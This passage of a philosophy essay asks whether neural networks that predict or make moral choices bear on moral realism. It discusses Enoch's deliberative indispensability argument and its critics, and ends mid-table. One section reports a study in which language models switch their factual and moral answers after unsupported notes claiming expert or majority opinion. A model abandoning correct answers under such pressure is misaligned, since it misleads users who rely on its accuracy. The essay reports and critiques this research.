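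To predict what Anna will do next, the model mainly needs information about her beliefs. If she wants a blue cup and thinks this red one is blue, she will reach for it. But the cup's real colour also matters, because she will put it back when she notices that it is red. A realist who wants wrongness to play a similar part has to explain how an act's wrongness can lead people who have misjudged the act to change their minds. The victim's distress might change their minds, but we can include that distress in a prediction without mentioning wrongness.

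### Pressure towards the right answer

Another way to look for a moral standard inside a network is to test whether the network resists bad advice more than good advice. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine language models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming that experts, or most people, favoured one of the options. They counted a note as misleading if it contradicted a correct answer and helpful if it contradicted an incorrect one. The notes gave no reasons.

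The researchers divided the rate at which models switched answers after helpful notes by the rate after misleading ones. The average ratio was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions, though three of the nine models had ratios below 1 on factual questions. GPT-4o, for example, abandoned 6 per cent of its correct factual answers and corrected 21 per cent of its incorrect ones. On moral questions the figures were 13 and 15 per cent.

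Kim and Flanigan suggest that models can check social pressure against a stable standard when the question is factual, but not when it is moral. Models learn about morality from varied human judgments, so a note about what most people think resembles the evidence they learned from. If this were right, it would favour the view that moral features track attitudes. Majority opinion is evidence about what people judge wrong, so it could change the answer of a network estimating this, whichever way the majority leans.

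But the experiment cannot support this conclusion, because the models' accuracy on the moral questions was at chance before they saw any notes. They averaged 50.3 per cent on the moral questions, with GPT-4o at 48.6 per cent, and 69.1 per cent on the factual ones. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, about half the answers will count as correct by luck. A model that switches with probability *c* whenever a note contradicts it will then abandon "correct" and "incorrect" answers at the same rate, for a ratio of 1. Even a model with perfect moral knowledge would get this result if the labels were random.

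Leading models usually score above chance on questions like these. Kim and Flanigan took their questions from ETHICS, the benchmark that Liga and colleagues also used. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the best prompts, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were 92 to 96 per cent accurate on its short everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o itself scored 94 per cent on the commonsense questions of a Japanese dataset, according to *JETHICS* (2025). In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), GPT-4 had already scored 96 per cent on questions about justice and 92.5 per cent on those about duties.

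The format of the questions may be responsible. In the 2023 evaluation, GPT-4's accuracy on short stories fell from 95 to 78 per cent when it was asked whether the narrator had done the right thing instead of whether the act was ethically acceptable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports a model that scored 87 per cent on questions about virtue but stayed at 50 per cent on duties and justice over a wide range of steering strengths. A model that gave the same answer to every question in a balanced set would also score about 50 per cent.

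Kim and Flanigan's data show another sign of trouble. At least seven of the nine models gave the same initial answer to 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, whereas independent guessing would have produced this much agreement on only about 360. Yet these shared answers matched the labels just 51 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for factual questions. The labels may not have corresponded properly to the options. Alternatively, many of the models may have tended to choose the same option regardless of the question. This would produce agreement without accuracy, because option A was correct exactly half the time.

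A better test would use moral questions that the models answer well without the notes. If helpful notes then changed more answers than misleading ones, the models would have some standard for filtering moral advice. The labels would still record what annotators thought, and Kim and Flanigan say they do not treat the labels as objective moral truth, so a model that had learned only which acts people condemn could resist the misleading notes just as well.

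## Enoch's argument from deliberation

A moral realist could concede that moral facts do not help explain or predict what people say and do, and ask why that is a reason not to believe in such facts. Harman's challenge assumes that we should believe only in what we need to explain our observations. David Enoch grants for the sake of argument that moral facts may explain nothing, but replies that explanation is only one of the projects we cannot sensibly give up. Another is deciding what to do, which he argues requires truths about what we ought to do. As Faraci (2012) points out in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch agrees that we should not believe in more kinds of fact than we need. But he thinks we can need them for purposes other than explanation.

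Enoch first made the argument in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), where he compared our reasons for believing in normative truths with our reasons for believing in electrons. He published a version in 2007 and a revised one in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Normative truths are about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. They include moral truths, such as that one ought not to steal, and more ordinary ones, such as that one ought to take warm clothes to the South Pole. Enoch's Robust Realism holds that some of these truths cannot be reduced to natural facts and do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

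### Two kinds of indispensability

A project is intrinsically indispensable if it is rationally non-optional, meaning that anyone who gave it up would be open to rational criticism. Trying to make sense of the world seems to be such a project, whereas playing golf does not.

Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if eliminating it would remove, or at least greatly reduce, the reason for engaging in the project. Enoch distinguishes this from an enabling condition, such as sleep. Scientists who never slept would soon be unable to do research, but the research would still be just as worthwhile. If they stopped believing that the things in their best explanations probably exist, they would lose much of their reason for looking for explanations. Enoch therefore thinks that science primarily needs this general belief. The belief in electrons follows from it and our current theories,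 and could change if those theories did.

Enoch requires both that something be indispensable to a project and that the project itself be indispensable. Hunting witches would have no point without witches, but people can give it up, so its dependence on witches is no reason to believe that witches exist.

### The argument

In Worsnip's summary, the argument is roughly this:

1. If something is instrumentally indispensable to an intrinsically indispensable project, we are justified for that reason in believing that it exists.
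2. Deliberating about what to do is an intrinsically indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberating.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

The justification is meant to be epistemic, the kind that good evidence provides, and not just based on the belief's usefulness. It is also prima facie, so other considerations could outweigh it.

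Premise 2 is plausible if deliberation means no more than thinking about what to do. A passenger who sees the woman take the purse can confront her, call the guard or keep quiet. The passenger might act without thinking this time, but someone who never deliberated would be at the mercy of impulse and circumstance.

Enoch changed his reason for this premise between the two versions. In the 2007 article, *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, a project could be intrinsically indispensable because we cannot give it up. In the 2011 book, it must be one that we ought not to give up. McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, consider this a significant improvement. Creatures designed to be unable to stop counting blades of grass would meet the 2007 condition, but it is hard to see how a belief could be justified because it served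 the counting.

The change also makes Enoch's views more consistent. He had criticized philosophers who try to derive what we ought to do from what we cannot help doing as agents. He objected that someone could still ask why they ought to be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something similar without the same commitments.

To support premise 3, Enoch contrasts deliberating with picking. A shopper who takes one of a dozen identical packets of cereal is picking, and she knows that none of them is the right one. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in philosophy is trying to make the right choice. Although the decision is hers, it isn't up to her which choice makes the most sense. In Enoch's view, she is therefore committed to there being an answer that she can discover and could get wrong. This commitment can be implicit, just as someone can search a drawer for her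 keys without telling herself that they exist.

Enoch also denies that a person's desires can supply the answer, because she can ask whether to act on them. The passenger wants to avoid a scene, but she may wonder whether that is a good enough reason to let someone be robbed.

### How need could justify belief

Enoch supports premise 1 with a general account of justified belief that he developed with Joshua Schechter. A nurse trusts a thermometer because she has other evidence that it is accurate. We cannot justify all our methods in this way. If we defended inference to the best explanation by saying that its reliability best explains our past successes, we would be arguing in a circle. Some methods must therefore be basic, meaning that we rely on them without deriving them from others. *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* asks why we are justified in using inference to the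 best explanation as a basic method, but not inference to the third-worst explanation.

Their answer is that we need the first method for something we are rationally required to do. A thinker has prima facie justification for using a method as basic if there is a project that she is rationally required to engage in, and:

- she can succeed in the project by using the method, and
- she cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

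A project succeeds if it achieves enough of its aims to be worthwhile. "Cannot" means not possible for people with our abilities in circumstances not too different from ours. Inference to the best explanation is no less necessary for us even if there is a remote possible world where mystical contemplation makes everything intelligible in a flash.

Enoch and Schechter take the idea from Hans Reichenbach's story of a blind man lost in the mountains. He finds a trail with his stick and does not know whether it leads to safety or over a cliff. He follows it anyway, because if there is a way out, he will find it by following the trail. They argue that we likewise act responsibly when we rely on inference to the best explanation, since without it we have no hope of understanding the world.

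They extend the account to deliberation. If our normative intuitions had no connection with what is really best, doing what we thought was best would have little value, and we could not deliberate successfully. We are therefore justified in relying on at least some of those intuitions. Enoch's book uses the same account to defend belief in normative truths.

### Whether needing a belief is evidence for it

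McPherson and Plunkett reject premise 1 because they think a practical need for a belief is no evidence that the belief is true. They imagine Hallie, who believes that when she sings in the shower she sounds exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey. Her friends have told her that she doesn't, and she could hear this herself if she listened carefully. A demon then tells her that it will torture every sentient being if she gives up the belief. Hallie now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep it, but no more evidence for it than before.

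To explain the difference, McPherson and Plunkett propose that whatever makes a basic method a source of epistemic justification must include some positive connection between the method and the truth of the beliefs it governs. They call this condition Truth-Directedness and leave open whether the connection is reliability, responsible pursuit of the truth or something else. For example, reading tea leaves does not justify beliefs about one's future, and the natural explanation is that the leaves have nothing to do with the future. It would be strange to explain this instead by saying that reading tea leaves is not necessary for any project that reason requires of us.

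Enoch and Schechter's account can handle threats like the demon's. A person who adopts a method because of a threat has reasoned her way to it, so the method is not basic for her. If the method was already basic for her, any success she has comes from the demon leaving her alone, not from the method. McPherson and Plunkett use Hallie mainly to show that practical and epistemic justification differ, and they offer other cases as counterexamples.

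In one of these, an AI called Sparky receives the same sensory evidence as a woman called Sally throughout her life. Sparky has the same powers of memory and reasoning, thinks about ethics in the same way and reaches the same conclusions. The only important difference is that Sparky cannot deliberate about what to do. Enoch's account implies that Sally has a justification Sparky lacks for believing in moral facts. McPherson and Plunkett find this very odd, since the two have almost exactly the same evidence.

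Enoch and Schechter's best reply is that successful projects are connected to truth. Nobody counts as good at explaining things if all their beliefs are far from the truth, and nobody deliberates well if what they think best has nothing to do with what is best. But this shows only that our normative beliefs must be roughly true if we succeed, and an error theorist can answer that we do not succeed in that sense.

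The blind man illustrates the problem. Enoch and Schechter agree that he is not justified in believing that he will survive, because he does not need this belief and survival is not rationally required. Suppose he were required to try to survive and could not take a step without believing that the trail led to safety. He would then need the belief, but that would not make the trail any more likely to avoid the cliff.

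### Free will

Another of McPherson and Plunkett's characters, Marjorie, has strong but misleading evidence that scientists prevent her decisions from affecting what she does. She would have little reason to deliberate unless her decisions had some chance of making a difference. On Enoch's account, she therefore has some justification for believing that her decisions make a difference, apart from anything she observes when she decides. We do not usually seem able to answer questions about cause and effect that way.

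Brendan Cline makes a similar point about free will. If a burst pipe actually explains a flooded kitchen, then there was a burst pipe. But even if deliberation requires a strong kind of free will, on which earlier causes do not determine our choices, we might not have it. To find out, we would have to look for explanations of how people come to choose as they do. Cline concludes that what deliberation requires is not an independent guide to what exists.

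A defender of premise 1 can answer that the justification is only prima facie. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, emphasizes that evidence against a method's reliability can defeat this justification. For example, we might be justified in believing in free will until we learned enough about the brain to doubt it. The defender can also object that Cline compares deliberation with correct explanations, although our best explanations can mention things that do not exist, as when chemists explained heat by a fluid called caloric.

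This makes the two cases more alike, but people who doubted caloric could do experiments with heat and friction. Deliberating about what to do gives us no comparable way to check whether we have free will or whether there are normative truths.

### What people do when they deliberate

Worsnip accepts the account of basic methods for the sake of argument, but denies that it supports premise 1 in the case of deliberation. The account is about which *methods* we may use, whereas premise 1 is about which *things* we may believe in. For explanation, one can get from methods to things as follows:

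1. Explaining is rationally required, and we cannot do it without inference to the best explanation.
2. So we are justified in using inference to the best explanation.
3. That method takes us from "our best explanations require electrons" to "there are electrons".

The corresponding method for deliberation would be to infer that there are normative truths from the premise that deliberation presupposes them. People do not make this inference when they decide what to do. The passenger on the train thinks about how the thief might react, what the owner stands to lose and whether the guard is nearby. The inference is part of philosophy, which nobody is rationally required to do.

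The passenger does use ordinary normative reasoning, and Worsnip agrees that we may be justified in relying on it. But even if this is the relevant method, its conclusions are claims such as "I ought to call the guard". Many of Enoch's opponents accept such claims and disagree with him only about what makes them true, so he would need another argument to show that irreducible facts make them true.

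Kelley replies that deliberators do not have to use the inference, as long as giving up the belief it produces would remove much of their reason to deliberate. This reply avoids Worsnip's objection, but it weakens the comparison with explanation, where we do use the method in question. It also makes the argument depend even more on the claim that needing a belief can justify holding it.

### How much deliberation needs

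Premise 3 may also be false. Enoch himself acknowledges that the more he builds into the idea of deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, but the less plausible it is that everyone is required to deliberate in that sense.

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, argues that the only deliberation we cannot give up does not need Enoch's irreducibly normative truths. He describes planning a drive to Scotland on Christmas Day. Only petrol stations will be open, he dislikes their food, and the chicken in his fridge will go off before he returns, so he concludes that he should make chicken sandwiches. Lenman calls this kind of thinking "schmeliberation". It judges options by our deepest concerns, such as love, pleasure, security and justice, and ignores the truths Enoch has in mind. It differs from picking a packet of cereal because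 a person can do it badly and end up eating a reheated pasty.

Enoch would object that our concerns are then arbitrary, because we just happen to have them. Lenman replies by contrasting a man who has an isolated urge to turn on radios, for no reason, with Albert, who turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor, which he loves. Albert has an hour free, nobody else needs his attention, and enjoying great music is part of the life he wants to lead. He can examine each of his desires in the light of thousands of others. His desires as a whole may have no further justification, but his choice is not arbitrary in the way the first man's is.

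Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, explain how deliberation can aim at something independent of our attitudes even without normative facts. The passenger might treat "protect people from theft" as a constraint on what she does. What the constraint requires does not depend on whether she cares about it, and she can be mistaken about which action satisfies it. Her attitudes do determine whether she treats it as a constraint, but they would also determine whether she tried to follow an irreducibly normative fact.

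Enoch replies that only a normative truth can answer a normative question, and that deliberation loses much of its appeal if normativity depends on us. The reply is most persuasive when applied to people with bad values. A slave owner whose desires fit together perfectly could schmeliberate well and keep his slaves. But if he began to wonder whether he ought to own them, he would seem to be asking more than which answer best suits his existing concerns.

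Lenman could say that the slave owner has begun to be moved by sympathy or justice, and is testing his other desires against it. Even if that explanation is incomplete, the example does not establish premise 3. It shows that people sometimes ask questions that their own concerns may not answer, but not that deliberation would be pointless if those questions had no answer. Lenman imagines Enoch giving up Robust Realism and still caring about his family, his work and justice. Enoch would then have nearly as much reason as before to think carefully about how to serve them.

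Faraci observes that a naturalist can accept even more of the argument, agreeing that deliberation needs normative truths and denying only that they are irreducible. A naturalist might hold, for example, that what the passenger ought to do is a natural fact about everyone's interests. Enoch's main objection is that normative facts are too different from natural facts to be identical with them. Faraci points out that naturalists already know this objection and do not share the intuition behind it.

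### The comparison with mathematics

In a 2016 collection, the philosophers of mathematics Mary Leng and Alan Baker compared Enoch's argument with the mathematical indispensability argument it is modeled on. Faraci (2018) reviews their exchange with Enoch in *Explanation in Ethics and Mathematics*.

Leng objects that Enoch's argument has normative premises that might make it circular, whereas the mathematical indispensability argument has no such mathematical premises. Premise 2 says that we ought not to give up deliberating, so anyone who accepts it already believes a normative truth. Faraci had tentatively raised a similar worry in his earlier review. Enoch answered Leng in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, and Faraci thinks the answer succeeds.

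The argument does at least add something to premise 2, which leaves open whether the truth it states is irreducible or independent of our attitudes. It could also give people who already accept some normative truths a reason to prefer Enoch's account of them. But an error theorist who thinks that nobody ought to do anything will reject premise 2.

Baker's comparison is more favourable to Enoch. Once we give up Quine's holism, mathematics no longer gets support from being part of science as a whole. Its support then depends on whether we can give up the particular projects that need it. Number theory may help to explain the cicadas' life cycles, but a person with no interest in cicadas is not irrational. Normative truths, by contrast, are arguably necessary for all deliberation. In this respect the argument may be stronger in ethics than in mathematics, and Enoch welcomed the suggestion. It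 helps him only if premise 3 is true, however, and the deliberation in Lenman's sandwich example seems not to need normative truths.

### From normative truths to moral ones

If the argument succeeds, it shows that we are justified in believing in some irreducibly normative truths. These might be limited to truths about prudence and not include moral truths, such as that theft is wrong. Enoch combines this result with a separate argument that moral truths are objective to extend his conclusion to morality.

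Enoch's separate argument concerns how to settle disagreements. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should take turns or flip a coin. Suppose instead that two researchers disagree about how to run an experiment on animals. One method is slightly cheaper but causes serious suffering. Only one of the researchers thinks the suffering matters, and she does not have to settle the dispute by flipping a coin. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not clashes of preference.

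Björnsson and Francén Olinder think Enoch's opponents can also explain the difference between the two cases. A person who insists on tennis treats her own preference as more important because it is hers, while a person who thinks it wrong to hurt the animals already believes she is taking proper account of everyone's interests. An expressivist can describe both people this way, because moral attitudes may serve to settle conflicts between ordinary preferences.

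### Kelley's argument from inquiry

Kelley accepts McPherson and Plunkett's demand for a connection with truth, and tries to meet it by replacing deliberation with inquiry as the project that justifies belief. A project is *zetetically* indispensable (from the Greek for seeking) if it is part of what makes creatures like us successful inquirers, whose inquiries reach the truth often enough. Enoch and Schechter had considered a similar restriction to projects concerned with knowledge, but rejected it partly because relying on normative intuitions seemed necessary for practical life and not for any such project. Kelley answers that deliberating about what to do is part of finding things out.

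Suppose someone wants to know where she can buy lion's mane mushrooms near her home. She has to decide whether to go to the farmers' market, whether to walk or drive, and what to do if an accident blocks the road. These decisions are steps in her inquiry, whereas eating and sleeping, which she also has to do, only enable her to inquire. Kelley claims only that a common and important kind of inquiry involves deliberation and would probably fail without it.

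The new argument has the same form as Enoch's:

1. A basic method is a source of epistemic justification if it is instrumentally indispensable to a zetetically indispensable project.
2. Deliberating in the course of inquiry is such a project.
3. This kind of deliberation depends on a commitment to irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we have prima facie epistemic justification for believing in those truths.

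Kelley defends premise 3 against the objection that finding the quickest way to the market is an ordinary factual question. Kelley replies that the inquirer must also conclude that she ought to drive there. Kelley grants that one can be as sceptical of this premise as of Enoch's, so the objections of Lenman and of Björnsson and Francén Olinder still apply.

Inquiry may also require only very modest normative truths, such as that one ought to take the best means to one's ends. When she works out which passengers are asleep, the woman on the train relies on that truth as much as the onlookers do. Someone who accepts it can still deny that stealing the purse is wrong.

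The new argument is only indirectly connected with truth. Believing in normative truths helps the inquirer find out where the mushrooms are, but that does not make the belief true. Kelley therefore adds an argument that the methods inquiry needs are probably reliable, since many people are successful inquirers. If one of these methods were unreliable, we would normally discover this and stop relying on it, and few of us would then be successful.

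Kelley allows for exceptions, including methods whose unreliability we would have no way of discovering. The method that leads us to believe in irreducibly normative truths appears to be one of them, because on Enoch's view these truths have no effects on the natural world. If there were no such truths, the inquirer's search for mushrooms would go the same way, and nothing she found at the market would reveal her mistake in believing in them.

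## Applying the deliberative argument to networks

Enoch's argument is about people who have to decide what to do. A realist could connect it to networks in three ways. A network might have to deliberate to predict people who deliberate. A network that controls something, such as an alarm, might have to deliberate about its own choices. Or a person might consult a network that forecasts what she will do, and find that she still has to decide.

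### Predicting people by thinking the matter through

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) contrasts two accounts of how people predict one another's behavior. On the theory-theory, a person relies on general information about minds, most of which she could not state. On the simulation theory, she uses her own mind as a model. For example, a chess player imagines being in her opponent's position, decides what to play, and expects her opponent to play that.

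Arithmetic is the clearest case for simulation. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, consider how one of them might predict the other's answer when he adds 123, 456 and 789 on paper. The obvious method is to add the numbers oneself and predict that he will get 1,368. Likewise, the best way to predict a mathematician's answer to a harder problem is usually to solve it.

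Jane Heal makes a general claim of this kind in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994). She holds that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. We may know some general psychology, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But to work out what someone with particular beliefs and a particular desire will do, Heal thinks we have to entertain those thoughts ourselves and follow their implications. One of her reasons is that nobody has managed to state a theory of how people allow for exceptions and background knowledge when they reason, yet a theory-theorist has to suppose that we all tacitly learned one as small children.

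If predicting a mathematician requires doing mathematics, predicting a careful moral reasoner may require doing ethics. A network that predicted such a person well would then have to compute answers to moral questions, not just record what people condemn.

However, Heal's claim is about how ordinary people think about one another, and she leaves open whether someone could do so differently. It might also be hard to tell which method a network uses. Heal imagines predicting other people's heart rates by disconnecting one's own heart and experimenting on it. On the definition of tacit knowledge she is discussing, anyone who could make predictions this way would have a tacit theory of hearts, because each feature of the heart that affected the results would play the part of a statement in that theory. So if researchers found the structure of moral reasoning inside a network, they might be unable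 to tell whether it was thinking about right and wrong or applying a theory of people who do.

A predictor that works through a problem may not need the right answer. If Nichols never carries when he adds, he will get 8 for the units, 5 for the tens and 12 for the hundreds, and write 1,258. Stich can predict this by adding in the same faulty way, and the correct sum helps him only if Nichols adds correctly.

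Nichols and Stich (1998) raise a similar point against Heal in *Rethinking Co-cognition*. Heal had explained our success at predicting others by assuming that people's thoughts tend to follow the connections between things in the world. Nichols and Stich describe Pam and Sam, who share a thoroughly false religion. Pam can still predict Sam's religious conclusions very well by reasoning from their shared doctrines.

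A third character, Jack, is an atheist to whom the religion's vocabulary means nothing. He learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and that bekongs succeed unless someone is "debinated". He also learns that Pam believes only Sam's "kong" could debinate him, and that kongs do not do this for people in Sam's condition. Jack can infer that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, even though he cannot think the thought himself. Nichols and Stich deny that we always have to think about the same subject as other people to predict them, though they agree that we usually do and could not manage without being able to.

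A predictor can treat moral premises the way Jack treats Pam's doctrines. Suppose a passenger believes that the rich have no right to their property and that the owner of the purse is rich. To predict that she will approve of the theft, a network has to infer what follows from her premises, but it doesn't have to determine whether they are true.

Moral judgments do not always follow from premises so neatly. A witness who sees her best friend burgling a house may have no rule for weighing loyalty against the harm to the victim. Heal's account is most plausible in such cases, since a predictor may have no better method than to weigh the considerations itself. Robert Gordon, another early defender of simulation, held that predicting someone "essentially involves deciding what to do". But in the passage that Davies (1994) quotes in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Gordon adds that predicting people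 whose minds differ from ours is not the same as deciding what we would do ourselves. We have to adjust for the differences. To predict a slave trader, we would weigh his hope of profit against his fear of shipwreck and give the slaves' interests no more weight than he does. The prediction depends less on what is right as this adjustment improves.

The predictor also only simulates making a decision. An error theorist could weigh the same considerations, just as a historian can work out what honour required of a duellist without accepting the duelling code. So a predictor may need to be good at moral reasoning, but only to make better forecasts. This is the argument from prediction again, with moral reasoning in place of a moral feature. The realist would still have to show that the people being predicted usually reason their way to moral truths.

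A predictor might also have to deliberate for a reason drawn from Kelley, who points out that even someone planning a chess move while staring at the ceiling may have to decide which moves to examine more closely. A network that chooses which records to search before making a forecast might face similar decisions. But these decisions are about means, so they require at most the modest truth that one ought to take the best means to one's ends.

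### Whether interpreting people requires finding their values correct

The philosopher Donald Davidson gives the realist a reason to think that a predictor cannot treat people's values as Jack treats Pam's religion. Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker from scratch. As *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020) puts it, the interpreter has to solve for the speaker's desires at the same time as her beliefs and meanings. Davidson's *The Problem of Objectivity* illustrates how these depend on one another with an example of practical reasoning. Sharp knives are better than dull ones, and this knife is sharp and that one is dull, so this one is better. The conclusion depends on both a preference and a belief.

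A person's behavior alone is compatible with too many interpretations of her attitudes. A passenger who moves her bag away from a thief may want to keep it and think that moving it makes it safer. She might instead want to lose it and think that thieves prefer bags that people have just moved. Davidson excludes interpretations like the second with a principle of charity, which Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, divides into two requirements. The interpreter must find the speaker's attitudes largely consistent with one another and with her actions. The interpreter must also take the speaker to be responding to the features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances.

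Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and he applied the same reasoning to values. He expected people who were right about the non-evaluative facts and fully understood one another to agree on their basic values. He took this to show that value judgments are true or false in much the same way as factual ones. If so, a network could not interpret people without finding many of their values correct.

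Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument, but thinks it supports agreement only on a limited range of basic values. To make sense of the thief, we may have to suppose that she wants money and would rather not go to prison, but not that she is right about theft. Davidson thought that questions of fairness, justice and social welfare were remote from the values that make someone intelligible as an agent, and he expected people to disagree about them. Susan Hurley, whose own account builds on Davidson's, distinguishes whether a value is intelligible from whether it is correct. We can easily understand a slave trader's letters and predict what he will do next without finding anything right in his trade.

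Nichols and Stich add that in later papers Davidson often required only that a speaker's beliefs be true in the interpreter's view. By that standard, two slave traders could each find the other's values largely correct. Davidson could reply that neither could be wrong about most things, but both might still be wrong about slavery.

Even if Davidson's argument succeeded, its conclusion would be weaker than Enoch's. Davidson thought it was unintelligible to ask where values are, and that an evaluative judgment is true if people apply its concepts correctly by shared criteria. His argument therefore doesn't support the existence of irreducibly normative facts.

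### A network that makes choices

A railway company might connect a network to a train's cameras and let it alert the guard, make an announcement or do nothing. When the woman takes the purse, the network compares the three options and picks one. If comparing options is enough for deliberation, the realist can try to apply Enoch's argument to the network itself.

The argument works only if the network has a project that it ought not to give up. Building the network to choose does not give it such a project, just as the creatures in McPherson and Plunkett's example did not have one merely because they could not stop counting blades of grass. The company could replace the comparison with a fixed rule, such as alerting the guard whenever a bag changes hands. Passengers might then criticize the company, but it would be odd to accuse the network of irrationality. A more sophisticated network might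 be open to rational criticism, as people are. But anyone who says so already accepts that there are truths about what a network ought to do, and an error theorist will deny that there are any.

The network probably does not need normative truths either. Suppose it scores alerting the guard at 0.7 and two other options at 0.2 and 0.1, then selects the highest. It will alert the guard whether or not any fact makes this the best option, so it needs only the scores, which are representations. Language models' answers about what they would do when they witness a crime are close to their answers about what is right, but that is also a relation between representations.

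Enoch could reply that human brains would also go on producing decisions if there were no normative truths. He claims that without such truths we would have much less reason to deliberate. This would apply to the network only if it were committed to there being a right answer that it could fail to give. Its designers can count its mistakes against a standard they have chosen, as they could with a thermostat, but this does not commit the network to anything. Kelley leaves open whether even people who deliberate believe in normative facts or merely accept them, which roughly means taking them for granted while deciding.

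If the network did meet all of Enoch's conditions, its need for a belief would justify the network in holding that belief, but not the engineers. On Enoch's account, what counts as a basic source of justification depends on a thinker's capacities. McPherson and Plunkett give the example of a godlike being that grasps the whole of reality directly. It would not need sense perception, so sense perception would not be a basic source of justification for it. If the network's output said that there are normative truths, but the network believed this only because it needed to, the engineers would learn more about the network than about normative truths.

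McPherson and Plunkett extend their objection about Sparky, the AI that cannot deliberate, to a case in which a demon temporarily removes a man's ability to deliberate without his noticing. An engineer could do the same to the network with a setting that lets it answer questions but not select actions. It is hard to believe that this setting could affect how good the network's grounds were for believing in moral facts.

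Even a network that makes choices would add little to the realist's case. People already deliberate, so if needing normative truths to deliberate can justify believing in them, people already have that justification.

### Forecasts of one's own choice

Now suppose that a passenger who sees the theft has a device that is extremely good at predicting what she will do. Its forecast can affect her choice. Let *D*(*f*) be what she does after seeing forecast *f*. The forecast is correct only if *D*(*f*) = *f*, and whether any forecast meets this condition depends on how she responds:

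| How she responds | Told that she will call the guard | Told that she will keep quiet | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| She defies the forecast | Keeps quiet | Calls | Neither |
| She goes along with the forecast | Calls | Keeps quiet | Both |
| She has decided to call anyway | Calls | Calls | Only that she will call |

If she defies forecasts, no device can show her a correct one, however much information it has about her. If she follows them, either forecast would be correct, so its accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one action to the other. If she has already decided to call, the forecast is correct because of her decision, so it cannot have been her reason for deciding. Hiding the forecast from her would avoid the first problem, but then it couldn't help her.

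A deliberator also cannot avoid deciding by predicting what she will do. Gordon's example is someone who wonders what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He pretends that he hears them, asks himself what to do now, and takes his answer as the prediction. Predicting himself this way requires the same practical reasoning as deciding.

Other forecasts, such as whether the thief will turn violent or the guard will come, can help the passenger decide. She might even learn from one that after a year's reflection she will think she should have called. If she trusts her reflection more than her first reaction, this is a good reason to call. But the forecast is only about what she will think, and she can still ask whether she will be right.

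This is the only one of the three adaptations that keeps the full force of Enoch's argument, because the passenger is the kind of deliberator he describes. Even if researchers could predict everything people do from their attitudes, without using moral facts, the passenger would still have to decide whether to call. But the network adds nothing to Enoch's argument, and his critics' objections apply equally here.

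### Whether normative facts would settle what to do

A perfect forecast leaves the passenger's question open, and Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that a normative fact would not settle it either. Clarke-Doane is willing to grant that there are mind-independent normative truths and that we know many of them. But alongside the property we refer to with "ought", there is another, "ought-twin", that applies to different acts. Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, but ought-twin not to. Someone who knew both facts could still wonder which to act on. It doesn't help that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

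One reply is that "ought" refers to a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word picks out a more natural property because the foods it likes all contain a certain chemical element, but this would not show that the community had better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative term, it will have a twin too, and the same problem arises. A realist could also deny that there are twin properties, but Clarke-Doane thinks we could still ask whether to be guided by the normative properties that remain.

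The most natural reply is that concluding that one ought, all things considered, to call the guard is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is a factual relation, there will also be "settling-twin", and we can ask which of the two to go by. If it instead expresses a practical commitment, then that commitment, rather than any further fact, closes the question. His second point is more convincing, because the passenger can know both what she ought and what she ought-twin to do, but she cannot both call and not call, and her deliberation ends when she forms an intention to do one of them.

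The realist can still say that we can't form the right intention without knowing what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane doubts this as well. On his view, to decide whether to save a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning, that we can help and that the child will otherwise die, but not that it would be good to help. This is close to Lenman's view of deliberation, and it is most persuasive in easy cases. Someone torn between reporting a friend and protecting him may know all the ordinary facts and still ask what she ought to do.

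According to Clarke-Doane, only some expressivists avoid the difficulty. They take the question of what one ought to do to be the same as the question of what to do, and they treat the second as more basic. On their view, someone who concludes that she ought to call the guard has not discovered a further fact that she must then decide whether to act on.

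## Whether moral attitudes could be enough for moral facts

Suppose that a network could predict everything people say and do from their moral attitudes, so that prediction gave us no reason to believe in moral facts beyond those attitudes. A defender of moral facts could still argue, as some philosophers do, that attitudes make acts wrong, or that they determine which property the word "wrong" refers to. If either view is right, a network that has learned what people condemn may also have learned something about what is wrong.

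The network can't show that these philosophers are right. To get from "people condemn the theft" to "the theft was wrong", one needs a further premise, and different theories of morality need different ones:

| Theory | What would make the theft wrong | Premise needed to infer wrongness from the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | A group's standards forbid it | The feature tracks the standards of the relevant group |
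| Response-dependence | People would condemn it under suitable conditions | People's actual condemnation would survive those conditions |
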